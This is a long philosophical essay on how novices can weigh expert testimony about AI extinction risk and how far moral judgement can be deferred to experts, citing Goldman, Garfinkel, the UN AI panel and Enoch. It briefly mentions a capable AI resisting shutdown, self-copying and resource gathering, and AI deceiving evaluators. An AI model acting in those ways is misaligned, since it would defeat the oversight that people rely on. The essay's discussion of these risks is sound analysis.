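The second step of the argument against relying on experts is that people have good reason to defer only to trustworthy experts whom they can identify. A reader who knows little history might take Zhao's word for what the Manhattan Project physicists believed because Zhao works at a leading AI company. Working on AI does not make anyone an authority on the 1940s, but outsiders often have only such clues to go by. Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes identify trustworthy experts by looking at how well rival experts argue, how many other experts agree with them, whether qualified people rate them highly, what interests and biases they have, and how their past predictions turned out.

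### How well the experts argue

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot check it, and exoteric if a novice can. Most people cannot check whether a certain training method tends to produce deceptive AI systems, but anyone can find out whether a company published a safety test it had promised. Experts rely so heavily on esoteric statements that novices can seldom judge the arguments directly. Even a novice who accepted all the premises might not know whether they supported the conclusion.

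A novice can still learn something from watching experts argue. If one expert answers every objection but her rival doesn't answer the ones she raises, the novice can notice this without knowing whether the answers are right. Goldman thinks this is some reason to believe that the first expert knows more. He puts much less weight on quick and polished replies, because a coach can teach people to give them.

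A listener could ask someone who says people can always switch off a dangerous AI system how they answer the argument that a capable system would try to stop them, and ask someone who predicts extinction why developers would not notice and correct smaller failures first. But both camps have had years to prepare their answers. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts who lack their skill. He thinks disputes about climate change persist partly because both sides seem to have good replies. Yudkowsky has argued about AI in public for more than 20 years, so a ready answer from him is weaker evidence of knowledge than the same answer from someone hearing the objection for the first time.

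### How many experts agree

Goldman uses probability theory to show when agreement between experts should impress a novice. Let H be a claim, and suppose that an expert, X, believes it. The novice should multiply the odds on H by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If X answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, this is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply the odds again by

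P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and reached the belief independently, Y's agreement also multiplies the odds that the belief is true by 1.5. Ten such experts together multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. But if Y believes whatever X believes, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether the belief is true or false, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. Ten experts who all rely on one source together multiply the odds by only 1.5.

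Followers need not be slavish for this to happen. Someone who adopts X's opinion 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, adds nothing either. Followers add something only if they are more likely to agree with X when X is right. Suppose nine followers each agree with X 90% of the time when X is right and 80% of the time when X is wrong, and otherwise judge separately. Each multiplies the odds by 1.125:

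| How the other nine experts reached their view | The ten together multiply the odds by | Probability of H, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 58 | 98% |
| By following X, but slightly less often when X is wrong | 4.3 | 81% |
| By copying X | 1.5 | 60% |

A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. If ten experts who all rely on one source say yes and three independent experts say no, the novice should favour the answer "no" by odds of 2.25 to one.

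Experts can be independent because they ran separate experiments, or because one checked the other's reasoning and found no mistakes. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that people may assume independence unless they have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees because two people in the same field have often learned from the same third person. Marshall made this kind of complaint about RAND's footnotes.

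Levy thinks novices cannot tell how much independence to expect from experts. Scientists often rely on one another, and properly so. For example, a biologist may accept the theory of evolution largely on trust and reject a hypothesis that conflicts with it. Only someone who knows a field well can distinguish this kind of reliance from groupthink, which climate sceptics regularly accuse climate scientists of. But insiders sometimes tell outsiders what they need to know. When Benson-Tilsen admitted that he had chosen his research largely because Yudkowsky was doing it, he gave novices a reason not to treat the two of them as fully independent judges of which research mattered.

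### Credentials and official panels

Goldman calls people who can appraise experts "meta-experts", and credentials are mostly a record of their appraisals. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes ranking a doctorate above a first degree, active research above a doctorate, and major grants and awards higher still. This ranking helps exclude people who know nothing about machine learning, but it does not settle the dispute about extinction, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all at the top. Bengio is also the world's most cited computer scientist, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, but neither citations nor a Turing Award shows that someone can foresee a catastrophe.

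Governments try to help by choosing experts on the public's behalf. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. According to the UN's FAQ, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them for their expertise, with attention to the balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members share a nationality. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Members must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

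These rules protect the panel from some pressures, but outsiders cannot easily check how well they work. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. The panel's report also contains no declarations of members' interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Disinterested critics are also hard to find. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

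Their objection to how the panel handles dissent is more serious. The panel is supposed to document disagreements as well as consensus, but its first report, in July 2026, presented a broad consensus and added only that "no member endorses every point". A novice therefore can't tell whether 39 members accepted a given claim or 21, or whether the specialists on that subject were among those who objected. This is partly a result of the panel's founding resolution. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left the panel's procedures undefined. By contrast, the member states of the UN's climate panel decide its rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing reports.

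The panel's sources also raise the problem of independence. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a blog post by the critic flyingpenguin, points out that the panel's account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model cites three documents. Two are Anthropic web pages, and the third is a post from the software maker Mozilla, written by a participant in Anthropic's programme for using the model. The post could add some evidence, since the participant may have seen the model at work, but the three documents are not three independent sources.

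The panel faced a further accusation in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, that it has close ties to donors who helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That is a good reason to want members' interests disclosed publicly, but it does not show that the panel's findings are wrong or which direction any bias would take. Some early backers of both companies gave money because they feared AI, so a member close to them might exaggerate the danger or judge the companies too leniently.

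The other major assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, recruits its experts differently. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. Bengio chaired the project, and the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. They described disagreements in the text instead of recording who dissented. For example, they wrote that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. A novice would learn more from this than from a consensus statement, but still couldn't tell how many experts hold each view.

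Bengio's several roles have also drawn criticism. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. The first reason the government gave was his position as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a funding programme that supports a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each arrangement may be proper but asks who checks them together. It matters more to a novice that Bengio has led both the UN panel and that report, because any agreement between the two bodies is not agreement between wholly separate groups.

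### Whether the companies' warnings are marketing

Money can bias experts without making them lie. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of this difference may be because the companies chose to fund studies of more promising drugs. Still, someone who knows nothing about cancer can find out who paid for a study and give less weight to favourable conclusions if a drug company did.

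Applying this to AI is harder because people disagree about what the companies gain by warning of extinction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of the charge that these warnings are marketing. One is that they advertise the product's power, since anything able to kill everyone must also be able to run a customer's business. Another is that they distract the public from harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that companies want governments to conclude that only a few large, well-connected firms can be trusted with AI.

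Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues first that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. More than half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey, most of them academics, put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Other people risked or gave up money to raise the alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Alexander weakens his case slightly by writing that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, just after saying that Hinton left a job at Google, but Hinton's departure supports the argument better than a lack of ties would have.

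Second, he argues that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, he said he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avert an arms race. Alexander also argues that such a plot would be stupid, because a company that tells legislators its product might kill everyone is inviting them to ban it.

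A novice can use the date on a document as evidence without understanding neural networks. Amodei described his fears in writing before Anthropic had any products, so it is very unlikely that he invented them to boost sales. People who give up millions of dollars to issue a warning are probably sincere too, although sincere people can be wrong.

Alexander is less convincing when he dismisses the charge about regulation altogether. An executive can honestly fear extinction and still prefer safety rules that happen to burden smaller competitors. A novice could therefore accept the company's warning as sincere and still ask outsiders to examine the rules it proposes. Another version of the charge doesn't involve plotting, and could be true whatever Amodei believed in 2013. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that people who promote AI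 and people who fear extinction typically both believe the system is powerful enough to deserve all the attention, which leaves little for the people who build it.

People on every side of the dispute have interests at stake. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Safety researchers depend on grants from people who take the danger seriously. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* cites a 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to Anthropic, had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government. Goldman thinks novices have particular trouble when a whole field shares a bias, because the other experts they might consult will share it.

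AI companies also control much of the evidence. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. After seeing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

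That may be a sincere reason, and even a good one for anybody who fears a race. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. They have to rely on METR, which has shown some independence by also concluding that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

### Judging Yudkowsky by his predictions

Goldman thinks an expert's past predictions may be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust them, because a claim that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who has watched astronomers get many such predictions right can infer that they know something, without learning any astronomy. Luck is an especially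 poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the only effective medicine from thousands.

Nobody will be able to check a prediction of human extinction in this way, so people look at the forecaster's other predictions. The best-known attempt to do this is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022). Garfinkel was responding to an essay in which Yudkowsky treated extinction by AI as virtually certain. He noticed that the essay alarmed people although it contained few new arguments, and suspected that they were deferring to Yudkowsky.

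Garfinkel's first example was Yudkowsky's failed forecast about nanotechnology. In 2001 Yudkowsky also expected his own small institute to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined that a small team in a basement would have a few deep insights and write an AI that could improve its own code. It would need little computing power and might soon transform the world economy. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and both have since proved central to progress in AI. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky remembers putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when his arguments still had important gaps. Garfinkel concludes that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time.

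Garfinkel admits he picked examples that made Yudkowsky look bad. A novice can't work out a success rate from a list of failures, because six failures would be a terrible record in seven bold predictions but a remarkably good one in 60. Garfinkel thinks the selection is fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. A forecaster's worst mistakes can still reveal a recurring fault, and all the examples Garfinkel chose are dramatic claims made with great confidence, as is Yudkowsky's forecast about AI.

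Commenting on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called a mixed record the "price of entry" for original work in a new field. More cautious people often have clean records because they made no big claims. Effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo considered this better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. He also objected that comparing track records favours people who state the belief they reach after hearing everyone else over those who state their own impression. On Lewis's account, people who state their own impression give others more to learn from.

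Garfinkel answered that the first person to have an important idea is not necessarily the best judge of how likely it is to be true. Pioneers may be attached to a theory, or may have believed it early only because they tend to be overconfident. People who were persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds.

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and still give his overall picture much weight. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of something and deserves only half that confidence, his advice about what to work on may hardly change. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Work to prevent a deadly pandemic can save humanity only if AI doesn't destroy it first, so on that estimate such work would matter in one case in 10,000. Shah thought it would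 matter in more than half of cases, which makes it over 5,000 times as valuable as it would be on Yudkowsky's reported estimate.

Both have a point, because they were considering different decisions. Someone choosing what to read about AI risk would miss a great deal by ignoring Yudkowsky, but someone dividing a budget between AI and pandemics needs a probability, and his record is a poor reason to adopt his estimate. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to defend his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves, but he stood by the evidence that Yudkowsky had been overconfident.

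Events since 2022 have made the record harder to judge. METR thinks that most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic probably comes from AI helping with the research. That is closer to what Yudkowsky expected in 2008 than the AI of 2022 was. But it is happening at a company with enormous computing power, not in a basement, so a novice scoring the prediction would have to decide which part mattered more.

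### Whether using this evidence takes expertise

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Anderson asks how citizens can govern themselves when so many decisions depend on science they do not understand. She is optimistic, arguing that they can judge who is reliable even if they cannot judge the science, often with only a web search for someone's credentials. As Levy explains, Anderson thinks people go wrong mainly because something discourages them from using this ability, so she wants more conversation across party lines and exposure to a wider range of information. Her method suits climate change, where there are recognised qualifications and nearly all the specialists agree. It helps much less with extinction by AI, where there are no recognised qualifications and no such agreement.

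The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* explains why experts are harder to identify in some subjects than in others. A cognitive island is a subject on which it takes an expert to recognise an expert. Novices have no test of expertise in the subject itself, and it is not connected to another subject that has one. Bridge design is not an island, because people who can't design a bridge can still see whether it stands. Nguyen thinks people can still find some good advisers on an island, but someone with poor judgement may choose advisers who share it, learn from them, and then choose the next ones even more badly.

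Anyone can check what AI systems can do today by watching a system finish a task or fail, so this subject is not one of Nguyen's islands. Claims about extinction by AI can't be tested directly, but they are connected to testable subjects such as machine learning and short-term forecasting. The results of the 2022 tournament suggest the connection is weak. A newcomer who reads only Yudkowsky's admirers, or only his critics, could therefore fall into Nguyen's trap without any prediction failing soon enough to reveal the mistake.

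Levy is more pessimistic than Anderson or Nguyen. He agrees that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are the right ones, but thinks novices can't use them to correct misplaced trust. An expert who passes judgement in another field is an "epistemic trespasser" and is usually unreliable. A novice who decides which of two climate scientists has the better record, or whose funding is more corrupting, does much the same with even less training. The tobacco industry, for example, paid for genuine research on rare causes of lung cancer, and it took expertise to see why that money was more corrupting than a government grant.

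Levy thinks people decide which experts to trust by extending the trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust a scientist who works at one. People who reject climate science also respond to credentials and suspicious funding, but they start by trusting the wrong institutions, so checking more carefully would not help them. Levy therefore wants to change the environment in which people form their beliefs. When people began trading with strangers, they developed trade associations, stock exchanges and regulations to replace personal reputation. He hopes similar arrangements could make reliable news sources more prominent and genuine experts easier to find than charlatans.

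His argument is strong for disputes like the one over climate change, in which well-funded people have worked for years to make bad evidence look good. But he chose disputes that have lasted. He acknowledges that a clear track record tends to end a dispute, so such evidence may often work well in cases that nobody now remembers as disputes. Arguments about AI are newer, and some of the relevant evidence, such as the 2013 record of Amodei's discussion and Garfinkel's quotation of Yudkowsky, takes no special training to understand. Readers do have to trust that the record is genuine and the quotation accurate.

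Imperfect evidence can also be useful. Suppose one expert is right 70% of the time and a rival 40%. A novice who picks between them by coin toss will be right 55% of the time. If the evidence leads the novice to the better expert in 60% of cases, this rises to 58%, but if it leads to the worse expert in 60% of cases, it falls to 52%. Levy in effect claims that people who already trust badly are led to the worse expert more often than not, and can't tell. Goldman needs most novices to be led to the better expert more often than not. Neither philosopher measures how often novices pick the better expert.

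Levy's remedy requires somebody to decide which experts are genuine before making them more prominent. He worries that governments and companies might abuse this power, but even honest officials would face the novice's problem. The UN panel is the sort of institution he has in mind, and it has had trouble showing that people should trust it. Some reforms would still help whoever turns out to be right. The panel could publish its members' interests and record who disagrees with each finding, and AI companies could let more than one outside group see their evidence.

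### Whether novices would do better on their own

Levy thinks that judging the danger directly, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, is even less promising than assessing the experts, because it requires much of the knowledge that novices lack. Someone who cannot tell whether Hinton or LeCun is the better judge of AI is unlikely to work out independently whether a superhuman machine would escape control. People who judge for themselves also take many facts on trust, so they are still choosing which experts to trust.

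Levy allows some exceptions. He notes that it may take less knowledge to decide between two answers than to find one, because a novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. He also accepts that outsiders sometimes do better than the specialists in a field that is corrupt or has a bad record. Nobody has shown a good record on the risk of extinction from AI, so novices who form their own opinion are not clearly replacing a better one, but they should hold that opinion with little confidence.

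People who can't decide which experts to believe can combine their estimates. Someone who found the AI specialists and the superforecasters of 2022 equally credible could average their estimates of extinction risk, 3% and 0.38%, to get about 1.7%. That is more than half the higher figure, so being unsure which group to trust need not mean treating the danger as negligible. But adding a forecaster who was 99% sure of extinction, with equal weight, would raise the average to 34%, so anyone who takes an average still has to decide whose opinions to include.

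## Whether moral judgement can be left to experts

Even a perfect forecaster would leave part of the decision to moral judgement. Suppose one tells three members of a licensing board that a new AI system has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of curing most diseases. All three accept her figures but vote differently.

Maya compares the expected gain with the expected loss. Let G be the gain if the system works and L the loss if it kills everyone. She votes to go ahead if

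0.95 × G > 0.05 × L

which means that L must be less than 19 times G. She measures both in years of life and counts only people who are alive now. If the cures would give the average person five more years and extinction would take away 40, then L is eight times G, and she votes yes.

Daniel does the same calculation but includes future generations. He expects that, if nothing destroys humanity, it will last for another hundred generations, each as large as the present one and living for 70 years. He also thinks scientists would soon find the same cures without the system, so people born later gain nothing from getting them sooner. On his figures, L is about 1,400 times G, and he votes no. He would vote yes if he thought nobody would ever find the cures without the system, because the gain would then reach all hundred generations and L would be only about 14 times G.

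Ruth votes no without doing the calculation, because she thinks nobody may impose a 5% chance of death on billions of people who have not agreed to it, however large the gain.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38% and AI specialists put it at 3%. Nobody on the board would change their vote if they learned for certain which group was right. Maya would switch to no if the chance were above 11%, and Daniel would switch to yes if it were below 0.07%, but both estimates lie between those limits.

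### Risking other people's lives without asking them

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) defends a view close to Ruth's. He imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. The driver asked his passengers, but Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

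Häggström would not object if the chance of a fatal crash were one in 10³⁰, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. So someone who insists on consent still needs a forecast, and a level of risk below which consent is unnecessary. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He thinks that risk is worth taking because AI might prevent some of the many other threats to humanity. Häggström declines to name a figure, but says his parameter is far below the current risk, which he judges to be at least 10%.

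He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 releases. A board that approved each system separately could therefore accept a total risk that none of its members would have approved.

Häggström could have argued from expected deaths, as Daniel does. A one in a million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and including the 10¹⁶ people who Bostrom thinks might live on Earth in future raises this to ten billion. But decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms, and Häggström considers future generations an impractical detour when AI might kill people alive today.

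He does not go as far as Ruth, however. In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse treatment. If each person could refuse a technology that affects everybody, one person could block it, and the progress that has made people richer would stop. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The outvoted minority would still face a danger they had rejected, as would people in other countries.

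Maya might add that sick people have not consented to wait for a cure either. Ruth can answer that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. People are divided on this, and the forecaster has no special knowledge of who is right.

### How values enter the forecast

The board could treat the 5% as a plain fact only because its forecaster was perfect. Ordinary experts make mistakes, and some philosophers think they must make moral judgements when deciding which mistakes to risk. Richard Rudner gave a classic version of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A chemist should want much better evidence before declaring that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison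 than an inspector needs before approving a batch of belt buckles.

The danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one is known as inductive risk. Suppose an evaluator must call an AI system either safe or dangerous, and wrongly calling it safe would do *r* times as much harm as wrongly calling it dangerous. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, the evaluator minimises the expected harm by calling it safe only when

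p < 1 / (1 + r)

If *r* is 9, the limit is 10%, and if *r* is 99, it is 1%. Two evaluators who both put the probability at 5% could therefore give opposite verdicts without disagreeing about any fact. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. Whether "probably" was good enough depended on what would happen if OpenAI was wrong.

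An obvious reply is that experts should report the probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. This point is weaker than his first, since someone who reports 5% need not decide whether 5% is low enough. But experts also make many smaller decisions before they reach a number.

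The philosopher Heather Douglas illustrates this in *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000) with studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. A pathologist may be unsure whether a growth in a rat's liver is a tumour or harmless. Counting doubtful growths as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while ignoring them may leave people exposed to a poison. Douglas told MSUToday that she continually found scientists justifying such choices by a concern about too much or too little regulation. Her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), rejects the traditional view of regulation, in which experts first measure a risk without making value judgements and other people then decide whether to reduce it.

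AI evaluators face similar choices. If a system gives a false answer during a test, they may have to decide whether it was deceptive or mistaken. An evaluator who mainly fears a catastrophe is more likely to count doubtful cases as deception than one who mainly fears losing a useful product. Each could then report a rate of deception that looks like a simple measurement.

Philosophers who accept the argument usually add that values may affect how much evidence to demand but should not count as evidence. For example, wanting a system to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Evaluators can also publish their doubtful cases and report the result with those cases decided each way, so that readers can see how much the decisions matter. Separating *p* from *t* is therefore still useful, but a board that leaves *p* entirely to experts will adopt some of their moral judgements without noticing.

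### What people lose by taking moral questions on trust

If experts' values affect the answer anyway, the board might prefer the values of people who have studied ethics. The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), gives a reason not to. She describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Eleanor asks a friend whose judgement is usually reliable, hears that it is wrong, and believes it without thinking further. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't find it odd if Eleanor asked the same friend for the boiling point of water.

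Hills thinks Eleanor may have learned something true but lacks moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain why eating meat is wrong and to apply those reasons to new cases. Someone without it can do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. An engineer who turned down a job at an AI company only because a philosopher told her it was wrong would be in this position. If the company later agreed to let outsiders inspect its systems, she would not know whether the objection still applied.

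Hills allows people to take moral advice, as long as they examine it and decide for themselves whether to accept it. She also grants that in some situations they may have most reason to defer.

Paulina Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people often rely on others' moral judgement and that there is usually nothing wrong with it. A couple planning a wedding might ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. They want the money, so they don't trust their own answer. Sliwa points out that further reflection could make matters worse, because they might talk themselves out of what the friend said. An engineer offered a job that would make her rich has the same reason to ask someone else whether it would be right to take it.

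Some people may also be better at certain moral distinctions because they have had more practice. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, and suggests that someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness. A friend can also help someone understand a moral judgement by explaining why an action is cruel as well as saying that it is wrong. A short online reply to Hills, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), adds that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad.

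Sliwa explains the odd cases differently. If a man beside a lake phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child matters more than his new suit, the trouble is that he needs to ask. Given that he doesn't know, phoning is the best thing he can do. Eleanor's mistake was to settle a controversial question by asking one person, when another equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Someone who bought a painting that might be a Monet would make the same mistake if they believed the first expert they met, although other experts thought it a fake.

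This limits how far Sliwa's defence applies to AI. Thoughtful people disagree about whether a company may impose a small chance of extinction in return for great benefits, so on her account nobody should settle that question by deferring to one philosopher. But her argument supports deferring on narrower questions. For example, an employee who wonders whether keeping quiet about a failed safety test amounts to lying could sensibly trust a friend who has good judgement and owns no shares in the company.

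### Whether anyone can check a moral expert

Anyone can check a weather forecaster by looking outside. Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about moral expertise as a puzzle for moral realism* (2011), argues that people have no comparable way to check a moral expert. They can only compare the expert's answers with the answers they reach themselves. If the answers match, the expert may share their mistakes, and if the answers differ, they can't tell who is wrong. In Nguyen's terms, morality looks like a cognitive island. McGrath concludes that moral experts are very hard to identify, not that they don't exist.

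Sliwa answers that people also lack an independent check on their own moral judgement, so McGrath's point gives them no reason to prefer their own judgement to a friend's. She adds that people rely on others' eyesight and mathematics, even though they can check these only by using their own senses and by doing mathematics.

Her reply about people's own judgement is convincing. Her comparison with mathematics is less convincing, because mathematicians who check a proof nearly always come to agree about it, while professional ethicists often do not agree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts how to advise doctors. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and ethical frameworks.

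*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that deferring on moral questions seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone who is no better a judge than oneself. Michael Cholbi raises another difficulty, which is that what makes someone a moral expert depends on which moral theory is true. Maya would look for an adviser who weighs consequences carefully, and Ruth for one who takes people's rights seriously. Each could find a distinguished philosopher who fits, and would still hold the view she started with.

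### Deferring to lower the chance of doing wrong

In *A defense of moral deference*, David Enoch (2014) argues that people are sometimes morally required to defer to someone else's moral judgement. He starts from the idea that, other things being equal, people should minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If someone else is more likely to be right about a moral question, following that person reduces the risk. A person who insisted on working out the answer alone would accept a greater risk of wronging others for the sake of their own understanding.

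Suppose an engineer is unsure whether to work on a dangerous technology. She leans towards thinking it permissible, but an adviser thinks it is wrong. She answers 60% of moral questions like this one correctly, and the adviser answers 75% correctly. On the same assumptions as in the earlier example of a novice and an expert, the adviser will be right in two-thirds of their disagreements, so if she follows her own view and does the work, she has a two in three chance of doing wrong.

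She needs a basis for the 75% figure, and McGrath would say that she has no way to measure it. She may still have some evidence, for example if she has often regretted ignoring this adviser, or if she knows that she makes excuses for work she finds exciting. Enoch's argument requires only that the adviser be the better judge, and someone with a large salary at stake has good reason to suspect that almost any sensible, disinterested person would judge better than they do.

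But she may not need an adviser. Declining the job looks safe, because she would usually do nothing wrong by declining even if the work is permissible. Under Enoch's principle, she should then refuse if she has even a slight doubt. Applied this way, the principle would rule out a great many jobs, which is one reason the condition that everything else is equal matters. Declining might also be wrong if she is unusually good at making such systems safe and her replacement would be careless. Either choice could then be wrong, and an adviser's judgement could help her compare the two possible wrongs.

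Enoch agrees that moral deference seems "fishy". He explains that people expect moral feelings to respond to the particular things that make an act good or bad. A good friend visits someone in hospital because the patient is lonely, not because visiting is on a list of right actions. Similarly, people would like the engineer to refuse out of concern for those she might harm, and not only because someone reliable told her to. Enoch thinks the same unease arises whenever people rely on moral evidence without seeing the reasons behind it. That explains why deferring can seem cold, but someone who might be harmed by her work would probably care more about whether she made the right choice than whether she made it with feeling.

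### How well philosophers judge moral puzzles

Enoch's argument helps only if some people are better moral judges, and professional philosophers are obvious candidates. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether details that should not matter affect philosophers' moral judgements less than other people's. They compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with doctorates, with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

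In one puzzle, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the first meant 600 people would die. The table combines the answers to this puzzle and a similar one about a nuclear accident:

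| | Chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths | Chose the gamble when the wording was about lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other graduates | 83% | 43% |

The wording changed the philosophers' answers by 47 percentage points and the other graduates' by 40, and the difference between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps some people took "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because participants who then answered a second puzzle with the opposite wording were influenced by the first.

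The participants also judged versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing another person's death. In one version, the person flips a switch to divert the boxcar. In others, the person pushes someone into its path or drops them through a trapdoor. Professors who specialised in ethics rated the two versions they saw as equally bad 26% of the time when the switch version came first and 56% when it came last. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. Only 99 ethics specialists answered, so their larger shift may be due to chance, but the results give no sign that specialising in ethics reduces the effect of order.

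Careful thought did not help either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest but were just as susceptible. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on these puzzles were just as susceptible too. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the effects of order.

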